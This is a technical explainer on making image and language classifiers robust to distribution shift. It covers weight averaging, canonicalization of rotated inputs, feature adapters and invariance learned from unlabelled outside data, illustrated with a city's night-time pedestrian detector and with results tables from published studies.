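Averaging scores helps when each model is more confident on the inputs it handles better. Wortsman and colleagues found this pattern for CLIP with a fine-tuned last layer. The fine-tuned model had larger margins between its top two scores on ImageNet, and the original had larger margins on the shifted sets. Suppose the original model scores "pedestrian" 3 points above "no pedestrian" on a night frame, and the fine-tuned model scores it 1 point below. The average is 1 point above, which matches the more confident model's answer. It is still not known why averaging weights works so well when every layer has changed.

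### Choosing the mixing weight without target data

The city can't find the best α by testing on daytime photographs, because source accuracy is a poor guide to how much fine-tuning has reduced accuracy on other data. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracy on the shifted sets differed by as much as 8 points.

Wortsman and colleagues recommend an α of 0.5 when nothing else is known. Choosing α with the test data would have raised the average on the shifted sets only from 76.9% to 77.4%. On six further shifts, an α of 0.5 improved target performance by 1.7 to 23.2 points over ordinary fine-tuning and lowered source performance by at most 0.3 points. The original model scored below 30% on two of them, satellite images and iWildCam, so its weights can help even when it does poorly on the task.

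Trying another α requires no training. A city with even a small set of labelled night frames could test ten values in an afternoon.

### Averaging several models

WiSE-FT is a special case of *weight arithmetic*, also known as task arithmetic. Write τ_t = θ_t − θ₀ for the change that fine-tuning run t made to the original weights. Developers can then combine several changes:

θ = θ₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + …

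This is WiSE-FT when there is one change and λ₁ = α. With T changes and every λ equal to 1/T, it is the plain average of T fine-tuned models, often called a model soup.

Averaging several fine-tuned models reduces the random differences between runs, but it keeps any change that they all share. If three runs move a weight from 0.20 to 0.30, 0.32 and 0.34, their average is 0.32, which is no closer to the original than a typical run. If all three runs used daytime photographs and became worse at night for the same reason, the city would need to include the original model in the average to reduce that shared change.

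Developers can also average the weights from different moments of a single training run. Wortsman and colleagues tried alternatives to WiSE-FT, including different learning rates and a penalty for moving away from the original weights, and only a running average of the weights matched WiSE-FT's best combinations of source and target accuracy.

### Subtracting an unwanted association

A negative λ subtracts a fine-tuning run's τ, which may weaken an unwanted association that the run taught the model. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* fine-tunes one copy of a language model towards a trait such as sycophancy and another towards its opposite, then adjusts the trait using the difference between their weights, which cancels out any changes the two runs share.

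The same idea can be used against bias from the data's origin. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (Tan, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that looks for mentions of substance abuse in clinical notes from two sites, one of which deliberately collected notes with many such mentions. A model can learn to recognise that site's writing habits and predict "substance abuse" from them, which fails once the site starts sending ordinary notes. The paper calls this *provenance shift*. The relation between the site and the label changes, so it is not pure covariate shift.

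In *When Prompts Interact*, Sheng, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested subtraction on five text datasets with a misleading attribute of this kind. They left the language model's weights fixed and trained only *soft prompts*, each a list of 100 vectors placed before the text. They trained one prompt on the task and another to predict the attribute, then subtracted a fraction of the second from the first. In a hybrid version, they started the attribute prompt from the finished task prompt and trained it on a linear approximation of the model, which makes subtraction more predictable.

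In training, positive labels were five times as common in one group as in the other, and the test reversed this ratio. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, where random guessing would give about 0.5:

| Dataset | Plain subtraction | Hybrid version |
|---|---|---|
| Drug use in clinical notes | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Hospital records (MIMIC) | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Hate speech | 0.45 | 0.66 |
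| Online comments | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| Amazon reviews | 0.95 | 0.97 |

On the hospital records, even the hybrid version did worse than guessing, so it had not removed the misleading association. These results are for GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The hybrid version also helped two small Qwen3 models, but with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model it scored nearly the same on average as plain subtraction (0.912 versus 0.913). The larger model did better with either method. Sheng and colleagues regard choosing the strength of the subtraction for an unknown shift as an unsolved problem.

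Developers who know where each example came from can more simply discard examples until the labels are balanced at each site. Suppose site A supplied 400 positive and 100 negative notes, and site B the reverse. Keeping 100 of each kind from each site removes the association between site and label, but discards 600 of the 1,000 notes. Tan and colleagues found that discarding examples this way raised accuracy on the worst group from 57% to 65%, averaged over three datasets. None of 15 more elaborate methods averaged above 62%. Tan and colleagues did not test weight arithmetic, and Sheng and colleagues' main comparisons do not include simple resampling, so it's unclear which approach is better.

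### Adding a small robust module

Weight averaging requires models with the same architecture and, in practice, the same starting point. One of them must already have the desired robustness. Averaging is easiest with models like CLIP, which can classify images before any fine-tuning. For a model without a classifier, *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2023) trains a final layer and then averages the resulting model with one fine-tuned further.

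Jain, Behl and colleagues (2023), in *Efficiently Robustify Pre-Trained Models*, avoid the need for matching architectures by moving robustness through outputs, as in distillation, but from a small model to a large one:

1. Make a small model robust with AugMix and DeepAugment, the augmentation methods described earlier. This is cheap because the model is small.
2. Freeze most of the large model, leaving only its later layers trainable.
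3. Give it three output modules, or *heads*. The clean head learns from unaltered images, with a copy of the original large model as its teacher. The robust head learns from altered images, with the small model as its teacher. A combined head learns from both.
4. For each new image, choose between the clean head and the robust head.

To make the choice, they run each head several times while randomly switching off some of its units. The spread of the answers, U, measures the head's uncertainty. They then choose the head k with the lower value of

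U_k · KL(combined head ‖ head k).

The second factor is included because a clean head can be confidently wrong about a distorted image. If the clean head has an uncertainty of 0.05 and a divergence of 0.8 from the combined head, its value is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. A robust head with an uncertainty of 0.10 and a divergence of 0.2 has a value of 0.02. The robust head supplies the answer because its value is lower, even though it is less certain.

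The table compares methods on the large CLIP model. The shifted sets are the five from the WiSE-FT experiment and ImageNet-C, and scene recognition is a separate task that measures whether the model is still useful for other purposes:

| Method | ImageNet | Average of six shifted sets | Scene recognition | Training time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 76.2% | 71.2% | 74.9% | |
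| Full fine-tuning | 86.1% | 65.8% | 72.1% | 2,500 ms |
| WiSE-FT | 86.9% | 75.0% | 72.9% | 3,950 ms |
| Jain and colleagues | 85.4% | 75.6% | 74.7% | 750 ms |

The method is about as robust as WiSE-FT and keeps more of the original model's usefulness for the other task, but its ImageNet accuracy is 1.5 points lower. Its largest advantage over WiSE-FT on a shifted set is 2 points on ImageNet-C, which contains the kind of image corruption that the small teacher's augmentation was designed for. Averaging weights takes almost no time, so the fairer time comparison is with full fine-tuning, which took a little over three times as long.

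Tuning a small part of the network gave most of the benefit. In a test with a ResNet-101, tuning 5% of the network raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 52.9% and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.1 points. Tuning 30% raised ImageNet-C accuracy to 57.5% but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points.

The city could use this method if it had a small model that worked well at night, whatever its architecture. Without one, it would have to use augmentation to make the teacher robust.

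### Do the gains hold for newer models and harder shifts?

Fine-tuning still reduces robustness. *Difference Vector Equalization for Robust Fine-tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP-type models severely reduces performance on shifted data. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) finds that as training continues, the model fits the source data better but gradually loses accuracy on shifted data.

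WiSE-FT still recovers much of the loss, but not always all of it. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) gives these results for a smaller CLIP model:

| Model | ImageNet | Average of ImageNet-V2, Sketch and R | Average of ImageNet-A and a related set | Under deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | 62.6% | 52.5% | 0% |
| Fine-tuned | 81.3% | 60.4% | 39.4% | 0% |
| WiSE-FT | 82.5% | 66.6% | 50.0% | 0% |

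On the naturally difficult images of ImageNet-A and the related set, averaging recovered about four-fifths of what fine-tuning had lost, but the original model was still better. None of the models was robust to tiny image changes designed to mislead it. Averaging could not preserve this kind of robustness because neither the original nor the fine-tuned model had it.

These tests still use CLIP-type models, and CLIP dates from 2021. Some recent comparisons do not rerun WiSE-FT. For example, *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) copies the scores from the original WiSE-FT paper.

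Researchers have also begun to use weight averaging outside image classification. *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025) applies it to models that control robots. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025), averaging Gemma-2-2B's weights from an early and a late stage of fine-tuning made it more likely that at least one of several attempts at a mathematics problem was correct. The averaged model was also a better starting point for reinforcement learning, reaching higher accuracy with less data. That experiment concerned keeping a model's answers varied, so it is only indirect evidence about covariate shift.

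## Can a trained model be made invariant without retraining it?

Weight averaging requires a second set of weights that already handles the shift. If the city knows exactly how its inputs will change, it may be able to keep its existing model. Suppose a contractor mounts some of the cameras sideways. A sideways photograph of a pedestrian still shows a pedestrian, so the developers want the model to ignore rotation. They can combine the model's outputs for several rotated copies of each frame, turn each frame upright before passing it to the model, or add a small network that corrects the model's features.

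### Why invariance preserves accuracy

If a transformation t never changes the correct label, and the model gives the same output before and after it, then the model is wrong about t(x) exactly when it is wrong about x. Therefore

P[f(t(x)) ≠ y] = P[f(x) ≠ y].

A model that is wrong on 5% of upright frames is also wrong on 5% of sideways copies of those frames. We can show this without photographs from sideways cameras.

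Invariance is often only approximate. If the model's error on the original frames is 5% and turning a frame changes its answer in 3% of cases, its error on the sideways copies is at most 8%. The developers can measure the 3% by turning their own unlabelled frames, so they don't need any target data for this either.

The model still makes every mistake it made on upright frames. Invariance doesn't guarantee accuracy, since a model that always answers "no pedestrian" is also perfectly invariant. The equation also applies only to copies of the same frames. If the sideways cameras are on darker streets, the model's error there equals its error on upright frames of darker streets, and the city may not know that error.

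### Averaging the outputs

The simplest way to make a classifier ignore rotations by multiples of 90 degrees is to run it on all four versions of the image and average the results:

f̄(x) = ¼ [f(x) + f(rx) + f(r²x) + f(r³x)],

where r is a 90-degree turn. Turning the input first only changes the order of the four terms, so the average is the same.

Suppose the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.90 when the frame is upright, and 0.40, 0.20 and 0.30 in the other three orientations. The average is 0.45, so the system misses the pedestrian in every orientation, including the one the original model got right. Kim, Kaba and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Inverting Data Transformations via Diffusion Sampling* that averaging may include versions unlike the training data.

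Averaging gives exact invariance if the transformations form a *group*. This means that doing nothing is one of them, each has an inverse that undoes it, and performing any two in a row is equivalent to another transformation in the set. The general formula is

φ(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g · f(g⁻¹ · x), summed over every g in the group G.

The extra g in front of f matters for equivariant tasks. If the model outlines the pedestrian, it turns each outline back before averaging.

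The number of model runs grows with the size of the group. Four rotations require four runs, and covering every ordering of ten objects requires 10! = 3,628,800. The group of all rotation angles is infinite. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Probabilistic Symmetrization for Architecture Agnostic Equivariance*, note that developers can average over a random sample instead, but the result may then vary a lot from one sample to the next.

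### Turning the input back to a standard form

*Canonicalization* turns an input back to a standard form, such as upright, before the model processes it. The model then runs only once. One way to define the standard form is to give every version of the image a score E, often called an energy, and choose the version with the lowest:

t* = the t that minimises E(t(x)), with output f(t*(x)).

An upright frame and its sideways copy have the same set of rotated versions, so the same version scores lowest for both, barring ties. This holds for any scoring rule and any model, but a bad rule would consistently select a version on which the model does badly.

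Sékou-Oumar Kaba and colleagues proposed training a small network to choose the transformation. The network's structure guarantees that its choice rotates with the image. In *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models*, Mondal, Panigrahi and colleagues (2023) tried this with pretrained classifiers and found that the network often chose orientations that did not match those in the training data. After training on CIFAR-10, the chosen orientations were spread evenly over the full circle.

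Their remedy assumes that the training images are already the right way up. They add a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability that the small network assigns to leaving a training image as it is. The table shows the results for a ResNet-50 that they fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 with each method:

| Method | Original images | Average over eight rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Rotations of up to 10 degrees in training | 97.0% | 57.8% |
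| Rotations of any angle in training | 94.9% | 90.1% |
| Learned canonicalization | 93.3% | 93.0% |
| Learned canonicalization with the penalty | 96.2% | 95.3% |

A second experiment left the main model unchanged. Mondal and colleagues trained only the canonicalization network and placed it in front of two models that outline objects, Mask R-CNN and the Segment Anything Model (SAM). The scores measure the precision of the outlines:

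| Model | Original images | Average over four rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN | 45.6 | 27.7 |
| With a small canonicalization network | 35.8 | 35.8 |
| With a larger one | 44.5 | 44.5 |
| SAM | 62.3 | 58.8 |
| With the larger canonicalization network | 62.1 | 62.1 |

The small network made Mask R-CNN perfectly consistent but lowered its score on the original images by ten points, because it often predicted the wrong orientation. The larger network lowered the score by about one point. For SAM, it added only 0.3% to the number of parameters and 7.3% to the running time. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) replaces the specially structured network with an ordinary pretrained one, which makes this step about twice as fast.

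### Scoring the versions with a foundation model

Both of these methods train a network for a particular transformation. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (Singhal, Feng and colleagues, 2025) avoids this with FoCal, which scores each version of the image using two existing models, CLIP and Stable Diffusion. CLIP gives a lower score when one class name fits the image much better than the average name does. Stable Diffusion gives a lower score when it can accurately predict noise added to the image, which is easier for images like those in its training data. FoCal adds the two scores with fixed weights and passes the version with the lowest total to the classifier.

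For this to improve accuracy, at least one version must resemble the classifier's training images, such versions must have lower scores, and the classifier must work best on them. These are the results on ImageNet, with no training of any of the classifiers for rotation:

| Classifier | Upright | Rotated | Upright, with FoCal | Rotated, with FoCal | Rotated, correct angle known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
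| ResNet-50 | 73.3% | 49.0% | 64.4% | 62.4% | 70.8% |
| Vision transformer | 79.4% | 58.8% | 72.7% | 71.2% | 77.4% |
| CLIP | 77.1% | 67.0% | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.3% |

FoCal raised accuracy on rotated images by 7 to 13 points. It also outperformed Mondal and colleagues' canonicalization networks, which were trained on smaller datasets and reached 60.5% with the vision transformer. But it lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on upright images by almost nine points, because it sometimes rotated images that were already upright.

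Whether this is worthwhile depends on what share of the images are rotated. Suppose a share q of the images have one of the eight rotations, chosen at random, and the rest are upright. Based on the figures in the table, FoCal improves overall accuracy only if q is above about 40% for ResNet-50 and about 22% for CLIP.

A system could apply the correction only to images that seem to need it. In a preliminary test, Singhal and colleagues compared each image's score with the scores of copies turned 90 degrees either way, and could tell with 95% accuracy whether the image was upright. More simply still, the city could have an installer record each camera's angle once.

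FoCal can also handle changes that are harder to describe than rotation. For unusual viewpoints, Singhal and colleagues used a generator to build a 3D object from one image and render it from other angles. On computer-generated objects, accuracy on the worst viewpoints rose from 12% to 62%. Averaging the classifier's outputs over the ten best-scoring views gave 84.5% accuracy across all viewpoints, compared with 79.5% for the single best view and 76.4% for ten random views.

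Rotating the frames at random was enough to produce most of the gain on video frames of real objects. Accuracy rose from 5.7% to 49.5%, and random rotation alone gave 38.8%. The researchers had selected frames on which the classifier did badly, so almost any change was likely to help.

The search is also slow because each candidate requires transforming the image and running both scoring models. Eight rotations are manageable, but adjusting colour or several settings at once typically takes 50 to 100 candidates per image, which is a lot of computation for a roadside camera.

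### Finding the usual pose without labels

*RECON* (Urbano, Romero and colleagues, 2025) finds the standard pose from unlabelled training data. It starts with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an input and then rebuilds it. This autoencoder separates an object's shape from its pose, but measures the pose from an arbitrary starting point. For example, if the training set contains 7s tilted by up to 30 degrees either way, the autoencoder may measure from an upside-down 7 and so record their poses as 150 to 210 degrees.

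RECON corrects this in three steps:

1. Find the training examples whose shapes are most similar to the input's.
2. Average their recorded poses, which gives 180 degrees for the 7s.
3. Subtract the average, so that the standard 7 is upright.

Smaller networks learn to predict the correction, so RECON doesn't have to search the training data for every new input. The table gives the accuracy of existing classifiers on rotated inputs:

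| Canonicalization | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1% | 57.1% | 52.4% |
| Autoencoder's arbitrary pose | 13.6% | 11.6% | 30.8% |
| Mondal and colleagues' method | 94.5% | 79.4% | 53.0% |
| RECON | 91.0% | 82.0% | 55.9% |

The arbitrary pose reduced accuracy on digits and clothing almost to 10%, the accuracy of guessing. The classifiers received consistent inputs, but in orientations they had never learned.

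RECON rotates the whole input, which suits a digit on a blank background. In a street scene where a person has fallen over, rotating the image to make the person upright would turn the road sideways, so neither the original nor the rotated image resembles an ordinary photograph. Urbano and colleagues suggest estimating each object's pose separately, but leave this for future work.

### Searching with diffusion

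Some transformations have too many settings to try one by one. An affine transformation can rotate, shift, stretch and slant an image at once, and a perspective transformation can also tilt it away from the viewer. A search that always moves towards a lower score can get stuck before it finds the lowest one, because scores from neural networks rise and fall irregularly as the settings change.

Kim, Kaba and colleagues' method, TIED, applies the idea behind diffusion models to the transformation instead of the image. It starts with a random transformation and repeats two steps:

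1. Make several slightly different versions of the current transformation and use their scores to estimate which direction leads to a more typical image.
2. Move in that direction, with a little random noise.

The differences between the versions start large and shrink over time. Averaging over widely spread versions smooths out small dips in the score, so the early steps find the right area and the later ones refine the answer.

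The tests of TIED used a classifier that scored 99.4% on unaltered handwritten digits. One scoring rule used a separate generative model of ordinary digits, and the other used the classifier's own confidence, which requires no extra model.

| Method | Affine, generative model | Affine, own confidence | Perspective, generative model | Perspective, own confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 55.5% | 55.5% | 88.0% | 88.0% |
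| FoCal's search | 86.4% | 67.0% | 89.7% | 86.5% |
| LieLAC, a gradient-based search | 94.4% | 73.8% | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| TIED | 97.0% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 89.8% |

With the generative model, TIED outperformed networks designed to be invariant to these transformations, which scored 95.1% and 95.7%. The scoring rule mattered more than the choice between the two best search methods. On affine transformations, replacing the generative model with the classifier's confidence lowered TIED's accuracy by 14 points, because a classifier can be confident about a badly distorted digit.

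TIED also works outside image recognition. Physical equations often have exact symmetries, which turn one solution into another. A network trained to solve the heat equation had an error of 0.011 on familiar starting conditions and 0.690 on transformed ones. TIED reduced the error on transformed conditions to 0.043. Training the network on transformed examples, without TIED, reduced it only to 0.081 and raised the error on familiar conditions to 0.031.

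### Correcting the features with an adapter

Canonicalization is less suitable for noise, because no transformation can restore the lost detail. Eikenberry, Liu and Lee (2025), in *Post-Training Augmentation Invariance*, correct the model's features instead of its input. They keep the pretrained network F fixed and add an *adapter*, E, a small network with one hidden layer. For an image x and s altered copies t₁(x), …, t_s(x), the training loss is

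1/(s+1) · [‖E(F(x)) − F(x)‖² + Σ_k ‖E(F(t_k(x))) − F(x)‖²].

The first term keeps the original image's features unchanged, and the second moves the features of each altered copy to match them. Neither term requires labels.

The original features keep the adapter from becoming invariant by discarding what distinguishes one image from another. Suppose F turns an upright image into (1, 0) and a rotated copy into (0.4, 0.6). An adapter that maps both to (1, 0) has zero loss. An adapter that maps every image to (0, 0) is also invariant, but it is useless, and its loss is 1. A loss that only compared an adapter's outputs for the two images would be zero for both adapters.

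Eikenberry and colleagues tested this on STL10, a set of photographs in ten classes, using features from DINO, an image model that learned without labels. They trained a separate adapter for each kind of change, and the final classifier saw only the features of unaltered images. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, then on altered ones:

| Adapter | Rotation | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% / 71.2% | 98.6% / 58.2% |
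| Anchored loss | 98.6% / 94.7% | 98.6% / 86.2% |
| Contrastive loss | 91.4% / 86.7% | 95.4% / 57.8% |

The anchored adapter recovered most of the lost accuracy while barely reducing accuracy on unaltered images. The improvement was much smaller for cropped images (98.1% to 98.4%), because DINO's original training had already made it robust to cropping.

A *contrastive loss* moves the features of versions of the same image together and pushes those of different images apart. It works well for learning features from scratch, but it doesn't preserve the features a model already has. The anchored adapter for rotation typically changed the distance between the features of two unaltered images by 2% of the average distance, while the contrastive adapter changed it by 257%. Any other system that relied on DINO's features would have to learn the contrastive adapter's features.

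A developer who needs only one classifier could train it on the features of altered images and skip the adapter. Eikenberry and colleagues trained all their classifiers on unaltered images, so their results don't show which approach is more accurate. The adapter's advantage is that several tasks can share it.

The adapter fails when rotation gives images of different classes nearly the same features, because it can't map the same features to two different outputs. To measure this overlap, Eikenberry and colleagues shifted and turned the whole set of altered features to match the unaltered ones as closely as possible, then counted how often an altered image's nearest unaltered neighbour belonged to another class. For rotated images, the rate was 0.1% with SwAV, another model trained without labels, and 13.1% with a ResNet-50 trained on labelled images.

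With SwAV, the anchored adapter raised accuracy on rotated images from 50.4% to 80.8%. With the ResNet-50, training failed, and accuracy fell to about 50% even on unaltered images. The city could run this check on its own labelled frames before training an adapter.

### Resampling and cropping

The equal-error argument requires the transformed image to contain the same information as the original. A 90-degree turn of a square image meets this requirement because it only moves the pixels. A 45-degree turn blends neighbouring pixels and cuts off the corners, so turning the image back cannot restore the original.

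In Mondal and colleagues' experiments, the outlining models scored the same on original and rotated images when the turns were 90 degrees, but the classifier lost almost a point with 45-degree turns. In the ImageNet experiment, ResNet-50 lost 2.5 points even when the system used the correct angle. Moving a 3D object described by a list of points causes no such loss, since only the coordinates change. With canonicalization, a classifier for such objects scored 90.2% whether or not the objects were arbitrarily rotated.

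Testing only a few angles also misses those in between. If a system tries only multiples of 45 degrees, an image from a camera tilted by 20 degrees will still be at least 20 degrees off.

### Too much invariance

The equal-error argument doesn't apply to rotations that change the correct label, such as those that turn a 6 into a 9. A classifier that gives the same output for every rotation of an image must be wrong about one of the two digits. Road signs with arrows have the same problem, since turning a left arrow upside down makes it point right.

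The autoencoder that RECON builds on mapped 6s and 9s to the same standard form. RECON distinguished them, but it can do so only when the handwritten digits differ in more than orientation. Its test was also easier than one with full rotation, because it rotated the digits by at most 90 degrees in either direction.

Limiting the range of rotations would keep 6s and 9s from being confused, but it would also remove the guarantee. Rotations of up to 45 degrees don't form a group, since two turns of 40 degrees make 80. Two copies of the same image tilted by different amounts therefore produce different sets of rotated versions, and the lowest-scoring version may be in only one of them.

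Unnecessary invariance can also reduce accuracy when the transformation doesn't change the labels. In another experiment by Mondal and colleagues, a ResNet-50 trained from scratch on CIFAR-100 scored 74.8% on ordinary images when training included rotations of up to 10 degrees, and 61.1% when it included all angles. Most photographs are upright, so orientation contains useful information. Michaeli, Maron and Soudry (2026), in *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation*, note that exact symmetry can be too restrictive when the data are only approximately symmetric.

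### Shifts that are not groups

Few natural shifts form a group. Fog, blur and darkness destroy detail, so they have no inverse. A new hospital's slides or a new camera's background may differ in ways that nobody can write as a transformation. Even when suitable transformations exist, choosing among them automatically is an open problem, according to Singhal and colleagues.

For the city, canonicalization would mean turning night frames into daytime ones. Singhal and colleagues tested part of this idea with 2,000 pairs of street images, each pair showing the same scene rendered by day and by night. The daytime version got the better CLIP score in 91% of pairs. But the researchers supplied both versions, and the test did not measure whether a classifier became more accurate. In use, a generator would have to create the daytime version and guess what was in the shadows, including any pedestrians.

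An adapter doesn't require a group or an inverse. The city could train one on daytime frames and artificially darkened copies, although the copies would only roughly resemble real night photographs. The adapter would also learn from a limited set of scenes, so its invariance might not hold on unfamiliar ones.

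## Can out-of-distribution data enforce an invariance?

Unlabeled photographs from elsewhere could make the city's model invariant to darkness in a wider range of scenes. Whether the city needs them depends on how well an invariance learned on some scenes generalizes to others.

### Invariance to a one-pixel shift

Convolutional networks apply the same filters at every position, and developers usually train them on randomly placed crops, so small shifts should not change their predictions. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, tested this on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. In one test, they shrank each photograph, placed it on a black background and moved it by one pixel. One network's top prediction changed 29% of the time, although people can't see the difference. They didn't search for shifts that would fool the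 network, as an attacker would.

Part of the cause is the architecture. Most convolutional networks discard some positions between layers, for example by keeping every second one. If a filter responds only when a wheel is exactly at its centre, moving the image by one pixel can shift the response from a position that the network keeps to one that it discards. In one of the networks tested, only every 60th position in each direction remains in the last layers, so exact invariance is guaranteed for only one in 3,600 shifts. Blurring the features before discarding positions helped, but a one-pixel shift could still change about 15% of the answers. A small network that kept every position was perfectly invariant, but keeping every position takes too much computation for large images.

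The training data also matter. Photographers tend to center their subject and fill the frame with it. Azulay and Weiss measured how closely each test image resembled its ten nearest training images. A one-pixel shift almost never changed the model's answer on typical images, but it changed the answer nearly 30% of the time on the least typical ones, even though the test used the same kind of cropping as the training. Augmentation had produced only what they call a *partial* invariance, which holds only for inputs similar to the training examples, rather than a *full* invariance, which holds for any input.

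### From one dataset or class to another

*On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks* (Lyle, van der Wilk et al., 2020) trained simple networks on handwritten digits rotated by multiples of 90 degrees. As training continued, a network's outputs varied less between rotations of the same digit, but more between rotations of the same picture of clothing, which it had never seen. Averaging the outputs over the four rotations, as in the previous section, would have eliminated this variation on both datasets.

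They also prove that a linear model trained on all the rotations becomes fully invariant if the loss is strictly convex. A linear model applies the same weights to every input, so it is much less able than a deep network to treat digits and clothing differently.

Invariance learned on some classes can fail to transfer to others, even within one dataset. *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?* (Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) tested this on handwritten Japanese characters, with 4,828 examples of the most common class and five of the rarest. Three versions of the dataset varied the rotation, the background brightness or the thickness of the strokes. These changes affect every class in the same way, but the networks were much less invariant to them on the rare classes. Showing the rare examples more often during training helped somewhat. The trend remained when every class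 had the same number of original characters and the larger classes only had more altered copies of them, so invariance depended mainly on how many variations of a class the network was trained on.

*In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) found more transfer. It compared ordinary convolutional networks trained on randomly rotated digits with networks that had rotation built into their structure. It measured how far the features of each image's rotated copies lay from their average, and divided this by the typical distance between different images. Lower values mean more invariance. If the copies are 2 units from their average and different images are 10 units apart, the value is 0.2.

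On noisy digits, unfamiliar alphabets and grey photographs, the ordinary networks were only slightly less invariant than those with built-in rotation invariance, and far more invariant than untrained networks. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that learned invariance "mildly generalizes", but consider built-in invariance the safer choice when invariance is critical.

Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2023) report the most favourable result in *Domain Generalization in Robust Invariant Representation*. They trained an autoencoder to encode an image's content separately from its angle. After training on digits, it could usually detect whether two rotated pictures of clothing showed the same item. Training on clothing and testing on digits also worked.

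### Why the verdicts differ

These studies measure invariance differently. Azulay and Weiss count every changed answer as a failure. Kvinge and colleagues compare their networks with untrained ones, a much easier standard to meet. In the test by Gupta and colleagues, each matching pair was an image and a rotated copy of it, so the model never had to recognise the type of clothing.

A network can also appear invariant because it barely responds to its input. When Kvinge and colleagues measured the final outputs instead of the features, the untrained networks looked the most invariant. This makes the result from Lyle and colleagues harder to interpret, because they measured the raw variation in outputs. Training makes a network's outputs more decisive, so they may vary more on unfamiliar images even if the network has learned something useful about rotation.

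The distance between the training and test images also matters. *Grounding inductive biases in natural images* traced where ImageNet models get their invariances and points to the data as the main source. It reports that standard augmentation slightly increased invariance to shifts and added little else. Training made the models less invariant to rotation, probably because most objects in ImageNet are upright. If invariance comes mainly from the variations a model has seen, more varied images should extend it.

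### Agreement without labels

To teach a model that darkness doesn't matter, developers need pairs of images that differ only in darkness. They don't need to know what the images show. Let f₀ be the city's trained model, f the copy that they adjust, t the darkening, S the source images and U a pool of unlabelled images from elsewhere. They could minimise

average over U of D[f(u), f(t(u))] + λ · average over S of D[f₀(x), f(x)],

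where D is a distance between outputs. The first term rewards agreement across the transformation, and the second keeps the model close to its original answers.

Suppose the model gives "pedestrian" a probability of 0.7 on a photograph of a deer and 0.2 on the darkened copy. If D is the squared difference, the first term is 0.25 for this pair. This term is meant only to make the two answers agree, so it doesn't matter that 0.7 is a poor answer for a deer. As with the adapter's loss in the previous section, the second term stops the model from reaching agreement by giving every image the same answer.

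The adapter learned only from images of its own task. An unrelated pool would extend the agreement to more kinds of image, and a simple bound shows what that could achieve. Let N be the daytime views from the city's future cameras. If no kind of view is more than K times as common in N as in the pool, then

P_N(answer changes) ≤ K · P_U(answer changes).

This follows from importance weighting, because no pool image needs a weight above K. If darkening changes the model's answer on 1% of the pool and K is 5, it changes at most 5% of answers at the new sites. If the pool lacks some of the new views, no finite K exists and the bound doesn't apply. Adding more images of the same kinds doesn't reduce K, but making the pool more varied can. The bound also covers only artificially darkened frames.

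A serious objection to using unrelated images is that agreement on deer may not spread to pedestrians. Zhou and colleagues found that invariance did not spread well from common characters to rare ones. To fix this, they trained a generator to imitate the variations in the whole dataset, then applied those variations to examples of the rare classes. The city can already darken its own photographs, so the pool is useful only for scenes that those photographs don't resemble. Street scenes from other cities are therefore a better choice than animals.

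A direct test would apply the loss to two copies of one trained model, using source images as the pool for one and the same number of outside images for the other. It would then compare the copies on a third set of images, for both accuracy and agreement. The next two methods use out-of-distribution data during initial training, so they provide less direct evidence.

### Uniform labels

Lee, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, add images that belong to none of the model's classes. With ten classes, they train the model to give each class a probability of 10% on these images. The loss is

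average over S of CE(y, f(x)) + α · average over U of CE(uniform, f(u)),

where CE is cross-entropy and α sets the weight of the outside images. This is stricter than asking for agreement within a pair, because every image in the pool must get the same answer.

A model with two classes and one feature z shows how the method works. Its output is σ(wz), where σ turns any number into a probability and w is the weight on the feature. With a label of ½, the gradient for w is

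(σ(wz) − ½) · z.

If w is 2 and z is 1, the gradient is 0.38, and a training step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers w to about 1.96. The gradient is the same when z is −1, so training on the outside images moves the feature's weight towards zero whatever value the feature takes. Ordinary training on labelled images restores the weights of features that really predict the label.

The benefit was greatest when labelled data were scarce. The table shows accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images:

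| Outside images | 2,500 labelled examples | All labelled examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 94.5% |
| House numbers | 68.6% | 94.5% |
| Cartoon characters | 70.1% | 94.4% |
| Varied small photographs | 72.5% | 95.2% |

Even cartoon characters helped a model recognise animals and vehicles, which suggests that very different images share unwanted features. But the wrong out-of-distribution images can lower accuracy. With 100 labelled ImageNet photographs, reduced to 64 pixels a side, adding pictures of scenes raised accuracy from 37.9% to 41.8%, while adding pictures of objects without backgrounds lowered it to 36.2%. At 160 pixels, the same pictures of objects raised accuracy from 33.4% to 35.9%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to predict whether a given set of images will help.

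The method also improved resistance to deliberate attacks. On ten ImageNet classes, accuracy under a strong combination of attacks rose from 48.3% to 53.8%. Neither experiment measured performance under a natural covariate shift.
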